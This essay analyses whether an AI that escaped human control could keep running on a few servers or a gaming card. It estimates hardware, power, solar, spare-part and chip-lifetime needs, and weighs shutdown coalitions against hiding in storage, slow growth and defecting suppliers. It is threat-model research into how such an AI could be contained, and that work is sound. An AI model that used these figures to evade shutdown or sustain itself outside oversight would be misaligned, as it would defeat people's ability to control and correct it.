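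Another commenter estimated that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would need between 100 and 100,000 GPUs. If it needed 1,000 or more, he thought, governments could probably keep track of all the data centres large enough to run it. Tracking would become difficult at 100 GPUs, and ten could be hidden in almost any room in a developed country. The number of GPUs needed will also fall. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years, it buys about a thousand times as much after 25 years, and better algorithms reduce the requirement further. He expected any system of controls to leak, as American restrictions on chip exports to China had done. A register of large clusters would therefore work only temporarily, and how long depends on how many chips a dangerous AI needs today.

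Once small machines are enough for a rogue AI, he thought the next line of defence would be large, closely monitored AIs that look for rogue ones. That would work only if developers had learned by then to make those AIs trustworthy. The argument from competition depends on the same condition, because lawful AIs that outnumber a rogue AI protect people only if they are on people's side. Ngo himself thought many of them might not be.

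### What a small survivor could still do

A rogue AI could wait in storage until the search ended or the coalition fell apart, and someone started it again. Waiting has drawbacks, because lawful AI keeps advancing and hardware in use wears out. Waiting makes most sense during a long pause in lawful development, or if the AI expects cheap hardware to become powerful enough for its plans.

A rogue AI could also grow slowly. If it started with eight chips and doubled them every three months, it would have more than 8,000 after two and a half years. Each doubling would give the coalition a larger target, but the coalition would have to notice the growth in time.

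Ngo's argument is about an AI that acts without human help. An AI backed by a government or a wealthy company would have hardware, money and legal cover from the start. Some participants thought people would probably release such AIs on purpose, with instructions to survive and spread.

Finally, a rogue AI might need to succeed only once. The argument from competition is about relative strength, which decides who wins a market or a long conflict. Byrnes argued that some harms depend more on an AI's absolute capability. An AI that could design a dangerous virus could still do so if better AIs existed, although those AIs might help people prepare a defence. The rogue AI might hold back because it depends on people to keep its electricity on, but only if it cared about its own survival.

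Few of the AIs Wijk had in mind could do anything like this. Ngo's argument is the stronger one for AIs of about human ability, as long as lawful development continues. His argument is much weaker if an AI is far more capable than that, has a powerful sponsor, or escapes after the world has stopped building better AIs.

### The questions that divide the two views

The disagreement depends largely on six practical questions:

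- How much hardware does it take to run a model capable enough to be dangerous?
- How long could a small site keep that hardware powered and in repair?
- How fast do the links have to be between the AI's machines, and between those machines and the outside world?
- Could an AI with little hardware make itself more capable, and could it do so fast enough to matter?
- How many copies would it have to run, and at what speed, to act at scale?
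- Who has enough spare capacity to host it, and could a shutdown coalition reach all of them?

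## The hardware needed to run a capable model

A machine that runs a language model has to hold all the weights in memory and read some of them for every token it generates. Memory size limits which models it can run. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads the weights, limits how fast a single copy can generate text. Arithmetic speed, which H100-equivalents measure, matters less to an AI that only has to keep running.

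Kimi K3 is a good example because it is one of the most capable models whose size is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token.

### Memory

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working space

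Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so at 4 bits each the weights would take up 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, or an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, explains that Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision and that the 4-bit weights need scaling factors.

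K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers has 896 blocks called experts, and each token uses 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. The machine has to hold all of the experts because the next token may use any of the others.

The working space is mostly a record of the text the model has processed and generated so far. In most models, this record grows with every token. K3 keeps a fixed-size record in 69 of its 93 layers, which reduces the memory needed for long documents. Spheron advises leaving well over 100 gigabytes free to handle several long conversations at once.

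The extra 160 gigabytes make the file too large for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a server has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough for 1.4 terabytes but 25 gigabytes too little for the real file. A server with eight B300s, a later version of the chip, has 2,304 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running large models, confirms that K3 runs on one such server, though it barely fits.

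Older chips also work if there are enough of them. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of installation instructions, includes a verified set-up of two servers with eight H200s each, which have a combined 2,256 gigabytes of memory and need a very fast direct link between them. The instructions also list eight MI355X chips from AMD, so a coalition could not rely on Nvidia's cooperation alone.

Running K3 on H100s takes four servers, or 32 chips. Three servers could hold the file, but each chip also needs its own copy of the parts that all the chips use. Those copies raise the total memory needed to about 1.9 terabytes. Even with four servers, each chip has only about 7 gigabytes left for working space.

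### Speed

To produce one token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory once. A single copy's speed therefore has an upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights per token

K3's 104 billion active parameters would take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A B300 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so eight of them can read about 64,000. That would limit them to about 1,200 tokens a second.

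That estimate is too optimistic, because every token uses most of the parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. If a 4-bit weight takes 4.25 bits including its share of the scaling factors, the file size implies that about 50 billion parameters take 16 bits each. Those come to 100 gigabytes, and the other 54 billion active parameters add about 29. At roughly 130 gigabytes per token, the limit for eight B300s falls to about 490 tokens a second.

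Real machines are much slower than this. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300s, which have about the same bandwidth per chip as B300s. The limit for 16 chips would be about 980 tokens a second. Each token took 8.5 milliseconds, but reading the weights accounts for just over one millisecond of that. The chips spend much of the rest exchanging partial results in each of the 93 layers and starting thousands of small calculations. Adding more chips would therefore do little to speed up a single copy.

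Better software can speed up a model without adding hardware. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. K3 accepts about 4.7 tokens per pass when it writes computer code and 2.6 when it writes fiction, because code is more predictable. Speculative decoding raised the speed on the same 16 chips from 118 tokens a second to 370.

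Spheron cites a test on 32 H100s in which a single copy of K3 produced only 5.8 tokens a second. An H100 has to convert 4-bit numbers to 16 bits before it can calculate with them, and the links between the chips in this test were slower than in the best H100 servers. But 5.8 tokens a second is about 260 words a minute, which is faster than most people talk and could be enough for an AI that doesn't need to work quickly.

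### Why the maker advises 64 chips

Moonshot's model card, as Spheron quotes it, recommends running K3 on "64 or more accelerators". That is at least eight times as many chips as the smallest verified set-up uses, because the recommendation is for companies that want to serve many customers cheaply.

When a server reads each weight once for a group of requests, a mixture-of-experts model saves less reading if the group is small, because different tokens need different experts. If each of 64 requests uses 16 randomly chosen experts out of 896, together they need about 68 per cent of the experts. The server then reads about 1.1 terabytes to produce 64 tokens, or 17 gigabytes per token instead of 130. Larger groups save more, but each request needs its own working memory, which more chips can provide.

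Spheron ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on eight B300s, the smallest single server that fits the model. Handling 64 requests at once, the server generated 2,073 tokens a second, or about 32 for each request. The total comes to roughly 130 million words a day. One such server can thus run dozens of copies of the model, each writing far faster than a person.

Speed varies a great deal with the set-up. Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs, ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at once. It got 298 tokens a second in total, or about 9 for each request. This was a seventh of Spheron's figure, even though Lambda used twice as many chips. However, the two companies used different workloads, and Lambda had to split the model between two servers.

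### Gaming cards and slow memory

The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the experiment by Air and colleagues fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, only if its weights are compressed to 4 bits each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated in August 2025 what such a card can hold. The 27 billion weights take up 14.6 gigabytes, including scaling factors. Epoch added 7.1 gigabytes for the model's record of a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2.1 for the software. The total of 23.8 gigabytes nearly fills the card.

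The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 68 tokens a second at the start of a text. The limit drops to about 46 when the record is full, because the card has to read the record too.

Eight thousand tokens are about 6,000 words, which is short for an agent that has to remember what it has tried. Epoch notes that some models write 20,000 tokens for a single answer. At that length, the record would take up about 16 gigabytes, and the 27-billion-parameter model would not fit even on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. The AI would have to compress the record, use a smaller model or choose a design like K3's, in which most layers keep a record of fixed size.

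A machine with a lot of slow memory can hold a large model but runs it slowly. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its 4-bit version needs about 640 gigabytes, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, so it fits on an old server with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The server has to read at least 16 gigabytes of active weights for each token, so if its memory delivers 64 gigabytes a second, it can produce about 4 tokens a second. A cheap graphics card can help by holding the parts of the model that every token uses, so that only the experts, the parts that vary from token to token, have to come from slow memory.

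Byrnes's corrected estimate relies on roughly this arrangement. Slow memory is practical for K2.6 because the model uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. A model that uses all its parameters for every token doesn't have this advantage. If the 27-billion-parameter model had a trillion parameters instead, the same machine would need about eight seconds per token.

Four tokens a second is enough for a conversation, but it is very slow for research or hacking. An answer of 20,000 tokens would take nearly an hour and a half. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows models up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at one of its hacking tasks. Writing that many at 4 tokens a second would take about a week, although part of the allowance usually goes on text the model reads, which it processes faster than it writes.

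| Machine | Model | Memory | Price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s | Kimi K3 | about 4,600 GB | no listed rate | 118 for one user, 370 with speculative decoding |
| 8 B300s, one server | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,304 GB | $54 an hour | 2,073 across 64 requests |
| 16 H200s, two servers | Kimi K3 | 2,256 GB | about $53 an hour | limit of about 590 for one user |
| 16 B200s, two servers | Kimi K3 | 3,072 GB | $84 an hour | 298 across 32 requests |
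| 32 H100s, four servers | Kimi K3 | 2,560 GB | $70 an hour | 5.8 for one user |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 40 billion parameters, 4-bit | 32 GB | under $2,500 to buy | limit of about 80 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 27 billion parameters, 4-bit | 24 GB | $1,600 at launch | limit of about 68 |
| Old server with a cheap card | Kimi K2.6 | 768 GB, slow | a few thousand dollars or more, mostly for memory | about 4 |

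The hourly prices are Spheron's from 12 November 2026, for capacity that the owner can take back without notice. They change quickly, and Spheron saw the price of H100s double in one afternoon. Renting eight B300s for a year, at $54 an hour for all eight, costs about $470,000. A small company could afford that, and so could an AI that earned as much as a few well-paid programmers.

It would also be hard to write a rule that covers all these machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's suggested limit on computing speed would just about cover the sixteen H200s in the smallest verified H200 set-up for K3. It would not cover the old server, which can hold a trillion-parameter model in its slow memory but calculates too slowly to reach the limit.

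### More ability on the same machine

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, a little over three months after those of K3. The new model has the same number of parameters and the same 1.56-terabyte file size as K3, so a machine that could run K3 can run its successor. Moonshot made it by training K3 much further and changing some layers so that long texts take less computation to process.

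The further training made the model noticeably more useful. Agent Arena compares models by how well they do in real users' sessions. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro did 5.1 per cent better than the average model there, compared with 0.9 per cent for K3. It ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. A supplier with eight B300s could therefore host a better AI in November than in July without buying new hardware.

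Moonshot left data on hacking out of its new model's training to limit misuse. As a result, the model solved 81 per cent of the problems on one of the company's cybersecurity tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The omission makes the model a little less useful to an attacker but does not change the hardware it needs.

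### How far behind the small models are

A coalition trying to shut down a rogue AI needs to know how capable an AI can be on a machine the coalition cannot reach. Open-weight models are the best evidence, because anyone can measure their size and ability.

In its August 2025 study, Epoch looked for the best open models that fit on one gaming card. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then drew one trend line through these models' scores and another through the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

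The small models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. The small models were 7.3 months behind on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months behind on an index that combines these two tests with others.

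The lag was longer, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This figure may be more realistic, because developers often tune small models for well-known tests, and Epoch warns that the real lag is probably somewhat longer than its scores suggest. None of the four measures shows whether a model can work alone for days, which a rogue AI would have to do.

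Epoch's result is also more than a year old, and the leading open models have since grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards. Moonshot's models went from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in 2026, while the RTX 5090 still has 32 gigabytes. The gap between what a gaming card and a server can run may have widened, but Epoch has not repeated the comparison.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open model of any size lagged the leading model by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because one can count as caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5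 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Kimi K2.6, which the old server in the table could run, scored 151.6 on the same index. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, scored 150.0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A machine with slow memory and a cheap card can therefore run a model about as capable as GPT-5, though only at 4 tokens a second.

Hacking ability also matters because an AI that loses its host might break into another machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as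 Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so the models might do worse against real companies. AISI also points out that its comparison can't be used to predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably more capable than any other open model at its release.

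In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not prove that the gap had grown since AISI's comparison.

Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public tests, and eight to ten months behind on eight tests whose questions are secret. Developers can deliberately train a model to do well on a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident.

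Moonshot's own figures fit this pattern. Hugging Face's copy of the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists K3 at 88.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of computer work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. By that test alone, K3 had almost no lag. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, K3 scored 43.5 per cent without tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3.1 Pro is similarly uneven. It beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 per cent to 58.2 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, but trails it by 39.4 to 65.8 on a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

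The best open models that run on one or two servers are, by a reasonable estimate, six to ten months behind the frontier. Models that run on a gaming card are probably about a year or more behind. These lags are short compared with the time governments take to reach an agreement, so a coalition that relied on small machines being harmless would have to plan for what those machines could run a year or two later.

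The lag also measures only relative ability. GLM-5.3 is about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking, yet Epoch reports that it turned published security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders with a better model could have found the same weaknesses first, but this would have protected users only if the fixes had reached them in time.

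### The falling cost of a given ability

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected what companies charged for running models on standard tests. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

Part of the fall in the price of running a model comes from cheaper chips and from competition, which forces companies to cut their profits. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at prices close to cost, and then subtracted the fall in hardware prices. They found that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about three a year.

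It is hard to infer how much hardware a model needs from its price. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on tasks that both could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Some of that 45-fold difference must be due to Anthropic's profit margin and DeepSeek's willingness to charge very little. Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3, although the two models are the same size.

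A rogue AI with its own machine would not pay a provider's profit margin. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on rented chips for $6.65 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charges customers $10. The saving would shrink or disappear if the AI could not keep 64 requests running at once.

Models that are cheaper to run are not always smaller. Developers have cut costs partly by building mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic per token but need more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. This design can be a disadvantage for an AI looking for the smallest possible host.

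If developers used the whole threefold yearly improvement to make models smaller, it would take nearly four years for a model as good as one that now fills a server of eight B300s to fit on an RTX 5090 gaming card, because the server has 72 times as much memory. Epoch measured a lag of only 6 to 12 months for gaming cards. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, is one likely reason for the difference. Some of it is probably also due to small models' test scores, which overstate their ability, and the closed models of 2024 and 2025 may have been smaller than K3.

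### Why an escaped model stays large

All these trends describe new models that replace old ones. If a developer publishes an equally capable model half the size a year later, an AI that has already escaped still needs as much memory as before.

A rogue AI could use faster software without changing its weights. One such method, speculative decoding, would require a small model trained to predict the AI's output. The AI would also benefit as chips with more memory became common. The first single server that can hold K3 uses chips that Nvidia introduced only in 2025. As companies replace such servers, more of them will end up with owners who ask few questions.

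Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, can quickly shrink an escaped model if its developer stored the weights at 16 bits. Going to 4 bits would cut a model of K3's size from 5.6 terabytes, which takes three B300 servers, to about 1.5 terabytes, which takes one. But leading developers may already run their models at 4 bits, as Moonshot does, which would remove most of this saving. Going down to 2 bits would probably make K3 noticeably less capable, and it would still need about 700 gigabytes, which would take more than 20 gaming cards to hold.

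Closed models may be larger than K3. One with three times as many parameters would take up about 4.7 terabytes at the same precision, slightly more than the memory of two B300 servers. It would need either three such servers with very fast links between them or a machine with a great deal of slow memory, on which it might produce one or two tokens per second. A medium-sized company could obtain either, but few individuals own such hardware.

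A rogue AI too large for a gaming graphics card would have to train or download a much smaller successor to run on one. The successor would probably be less capable, so the AI would have reason to look for a larger host first.

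## Electricity and spare parts: how long a small site can keep going

A supplier with a large enough machine also has to power and repair it. For a single server, electricity costs little compared with the chips, and spare parts matter only if it runs for years.

### What the machines draw

A gaming computer with an RTX 5090 card draws about 750 watts under heavy load. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists 575 watts for the card alone, and SlashGear's *How Much Power The Nvidia RTX 5090 Can Actually Pull* reports an average of 559 watts in a demanding game. The rest of the 750 watts is an allowance for the processor, memory and fans.

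A workstation with a lot of memory needs much less power. TweakTown's *Apple Mac Studio cluster* reports that a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip ran DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on about 200 watts. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists maximums of 115 to 295 watts for older Mac Studios, which is consistent with that figure.

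An eight-GPU server needs far more power. NVIDIA lists 14.5 kilowatts for its DGX B300 and up to 14.3 kilowatts for the older DGX B200. The B300 weighs 168 kilograms, has twelve power inlets and gives off as much heat as ten electric space heaters. Its fans move about 42 cubic metres of air a minute.

Servers often draw less than their maximum. Vultr's *Hardware Overview*, a guide from a cloud company, puts a B200 chip at about 140 watts when idle and up to 1,000 under load. Chips that generate text for only a few users spend much of their time waiting, so 10 kilowatts is a reasonable average. Over a year, that comes to:

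10 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 87,600 kilowatt-hours

At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American homes and businesses pay, the server's electricity costs $13,140 a year. The server uses about as much electricity as eight average American homes, which each use about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Machine | Power | Kilowatt-hours a year | Cost a year | Average American homes |
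|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-memory workstation | 0.2 kW | 1,750 | $260 | 0.16 |
| Gaming computer | 0.75 kW | 6,570 | $990 | 0.6 |
| Eight-GPU server, typical load | 10 kW | 87,600 | $13,140 | 8 |
| Eight-GPU server, maximum | 14.5 kW | 127,000 | $19,050 | 11.5 |

The average American business customer uses roughly 75,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, somewhat less than the server uses at its typical load. A small restaurant can use more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours. In a warm place, air conditioning would add perhaps a quarter to the server's consumption.

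Renting eight B300s costs about $470,000 a year, 25 times the cost of the electricity they use at full power. Spheron's test server generated about 130 million words a day and would use at most $52 worth of electricity a day. A coalition could not stop a rogue AI by making electricity more expensive, so it would have to cut off the supply.

### Running without a grid

How many solar panels a site needs depends on the weather in its darkest season. Engineers express sunshine as the number of hours of full-strength sun that would deliver the same energy as a whole day. The calculation here assumes four such hours a day, which is realistic for winter in a sunny region such as the American Southwest, and a loss of 20 per cent in the wiring, battery and electronics:

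panel capacity = energy used per day ÷ (hours of full sun × 0.8)

Each kilowatt of panels produces 3.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The gaming computer uses 18 kilowatt-hours a day, so it needs 18 ÷ 3.2 = 5.6 kilowatts of panels. The server uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day and needs 75 kilowatts of panels. A typical panel produces 450 watts and covers 2 square metres. Rows of panels need gaps so that they don't shade one another, so the land required is about two and a half times the area of the panels.

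| | Gaming computer | Server at 10 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 13 | 167 |
| Battery for two days | 36 kWh | 480 kWh |
| Land | about 65 square metres | about 835 square metres |

The gaming computer's panels would fit on the roof of a large house, and three home batteries would run it for two days without sun. The server would need a plot slightly larger than three tennis courts and about 36 home batteries. If panels cost $1,500 per kilowatt and batteries $250 per kilowatt-hour, the server's system would cost about $230,000, half the cost of renting the chips for a year. The gaming computer's system would cost about $17,000, more than eight times the $1,999 launch price of its graphics card.

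Solar power is much harder to rely on in cloudy places. A December day in northern Germany may bring only one hour of full-strength sun, so the server would need nearly 670 panels, covering about half a football pitch. A diesel generator would be easier. Using roughly 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would burn 26,000 litres a year, less than one large tanker lorry carries. But the generator would need regular servicing, and a coalition could try to cut off its fuel.

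An AI that only needs to survive could do without most of the battery. It could run while the sun shone and shut down at night, since its weights would stay stored on disk. It would get much less done, and the daily heating and cooling would wear the hardware.

Someone has to put up the solar panels and connect them. An AI without robots or human helpers could not do this, but a defecting supplier could hire an ordinary installer.

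### What breaks, and how often

Most faults in a GPU server interrupt its work without ruining any parts. The best records of faults come from companies that train models on thousands of servers at once, because a fault in one server can stop the whole job.

Meta counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. The most common cause was the GPUs' fast memory, at 22.9 per cent, followed by devices on the internal connections between a server's parts, at 18 per cent. GPU calculation errors caused 7.4 per cent, solid-state drives 4.4 per cent and cooling only 0.3 per cent.

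Some faults produce wrong numbers without any warning. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Its engineers ran the same calculations on many servers and looked for the one whose results differed. A rogue AI with a single server could compare its eight GPUs in the same way, but it would have no second machine to check the rest of the hardware against.

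Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a smaller cluster in South Korea, which had 63 servers with eight B200s each. That is about twice Meta's rate per server, perhaps because the chips were new and because Lablup also counted servers that merely slowed down. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. A site with only one server might therefore have far more trouble than average, or almost none.

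The prescribed response to the GPU error codes that Lablup lists is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites one study in which restarting the job on the same hardware, without a reset or repair, resolved 73 per cent of failures. In another, covering 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, such restarts resolved only 22.7 per cent.

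How long an isolated site's spare parts last depends on how often parts have to be replaced, and few studies count replacements. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examined Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips no longer started up, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors that the chips could not repair. The H100s had run for a combined 243 years, so their replacement rate was 0.8 per cent a year. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would need 0.33 GPU replacements on average over five years.

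Other parts of a server fail too. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If those percentages refer to servers, one server would have one to three hardware failures in five years.

| Source | What it counts | Expected for one server over five years |
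|---|---|---|
| Lablup | failures of any kind, including slowdowns | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | interruptions to training | 4.2 |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | hardware failures | 1.2 to 3 |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | replaced GPUs | 0.33 |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | replaced GPUs | 0.15 |

If GPUs fail independently at Delta's H100 rate, a server with one spare GPU has a 96 per cent chance of lasting five years without running out. But that rate is based on only two replacements, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the server would need an average of 1.2 replacement GPUs over five years, and two spares would have an 88 per cent chance of being enough. Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions, at about half of their capacity or less on average, with liquid cooling that kept them at around 40 degrees Celsius.

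Some people cite a much higher figure of 9 per cent a year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces it to Meta's training of Llama 3, a 2024 model, and points out that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which did not require a new card. Even if every interruption had required one, a server would use up fewer than four GPUs in five years.

A careful supplier would also keep spare fans, drives and power supplies. Some servers come with more parts than they need. According to NVIDIA, a DGX B200 has six power supplies and keeps working with only three, though the maximum power for each GPU then drops from 1,000 watts to 800. A second complete server would provide eight spare GPUs and at least one of every other part.

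Repairs also take staff. Delta's servers were available more than 99 per cent of the time, and technicians needed an average of 2.2 hours to get a failed H100 server working again. An operator can reset most servers remotely, but a person or a robot has to replace a failed GPU. A model that needs all eight of a server's GPUs can't run until then, while a smaller model could keep running on the other seven.

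### How long chips last

These calculations assume that chips don't wear out within five years. Tom's Hardware reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that chips might last only one to three years under heavy use, citing an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose identity it could not verify. Goedecke concludes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding certain.

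The evidence for longer chip lives is better. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full load. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight years, in neither case because the chips had stopped working. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also says chips last eight years or more, according to a Russian news report, *Nvidia* (2026), though his company benefits if buyers believe it.

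Cooling greatly affects how long GPUs last. Goedecke cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 90 per cent of the GPUs closest to the cold air still worked after six years, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those farthest from it. If each GPU has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight in a server survive. If each has a 60 per cent chance, that falls below 2 per cent, and the site would lose about three of the eight. An improvised site with poor cooling would therefore need several spares, while a good data centre might need one.

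### Would an AI that destroyed the economy doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. The group was responding to Yudkowsky's warning that losing to a powerful AI could mean everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Power stations would lose their operators, and nobody would replace broken parts. The group estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, after which the AI would need new ones.

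Making advanced GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies, and the steps are spread across different countries. Engineers learn much of the necessary skill on the job from other engineers rather than from manuals. Rival companies have found this skill hard to copy, even with plenty of money and staff.

A very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself. AI Impacts says the AI could not be sure without trying, and that people would notice it making chips or running its own electric grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or coerce people with the skills, but it would need all the relevant people, across many countries. AI Impacts accepts that the AI might not care about surviving, but thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone.

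The argument is convincing when applied to a spur-of-the-moment attack, but less so when applied to an AI that plans ahead. Such an AI would only have to be confident, when it lost its human suppliers, that it could build a working chip factory before its chips ran out. It would also have to weigh the risk of failing against the risk that people would shut it down or build a rival while it waited.

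If people were gone, a rogue AI could keep running for a time by taking over all the chips, batteries and fuel they had left behind. Power stations could run much longer between fuel deliveries if data centres were their only customers, though someone or something would have to keep the grid stable after the sudden fall in demand. An AI that reduced itself to one server could run on solar power without the grid.

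If a rogue AI had ten servers and used each for six years before starting the next, they would in theory last 60 years, but some parts age even in storage. BGR's *What Is The Lifespan Of A Data Center?* reports that batteries and capacitors (small components that store charge) tend to fail after five to seven years, though capacitors would be far easier for an AI to make than GPUs. Light use would also save power and keep the chips cooler. But the AI would have to avoid switching them on and off too often, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a GPU and its server, as Cui and colleagues note.

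A commenter on the AI Impacts post similarly complained that it overlooked obvious ways for the AI to ease its problems because it never considered them from the AI's side. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how many more. The hardware figures suggest that a single server with spares could run for five to ten years, and a large stockpile could stretch that to decades. Whether an AI could rebuild the chip industry in that time depends on how good its robots are and how quickly it can acquire the unwritten skills, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

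### When only a coalition withholds

A shutdown coalition would leave the economy running, and factories would keep making GPUs for everyone else. This would make it much easier for the AI to keep its site going. It would need only one supplier willing to buy a spare GPU every few years, possibly second-hand, and pay a technician to install it.

Old hardware is also worth keeping in service. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58, six years after Amazon's cloud first offered it. Many small companies will therefore own working chips that the largest cloud companies no longer want. To keep a rogue AI from getting parts, a coalition would have to control repairs and the second-hand trade as well as the sale of new chips.

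Even a complete cutoff of spare parts would take a long time to shut down a small site. A well-cooled server with a spare GPU or two would probably keep running for five years or more after the last delivery. Losing grid power would stop it within minutes or hours unless the site had batteries, solar panels or a generator.

A refusal to sell parts would hurt a large operation sooner than a small one. At Delta's H100 rate, a site with 1,000 servers would have to replace about 66 GPUs a year, and at the rates Meta and Lablup recorded, it would be interrupted two to five times a day. It would need technicians on site and regular deliveries, and would steadily lose capacity without them.

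AI Impacts' reasoning also suggests that a rogue AI that wanted to survive would leave people and their factories alone while it still needed them. Its supplier would then have little reason to stop serving it.

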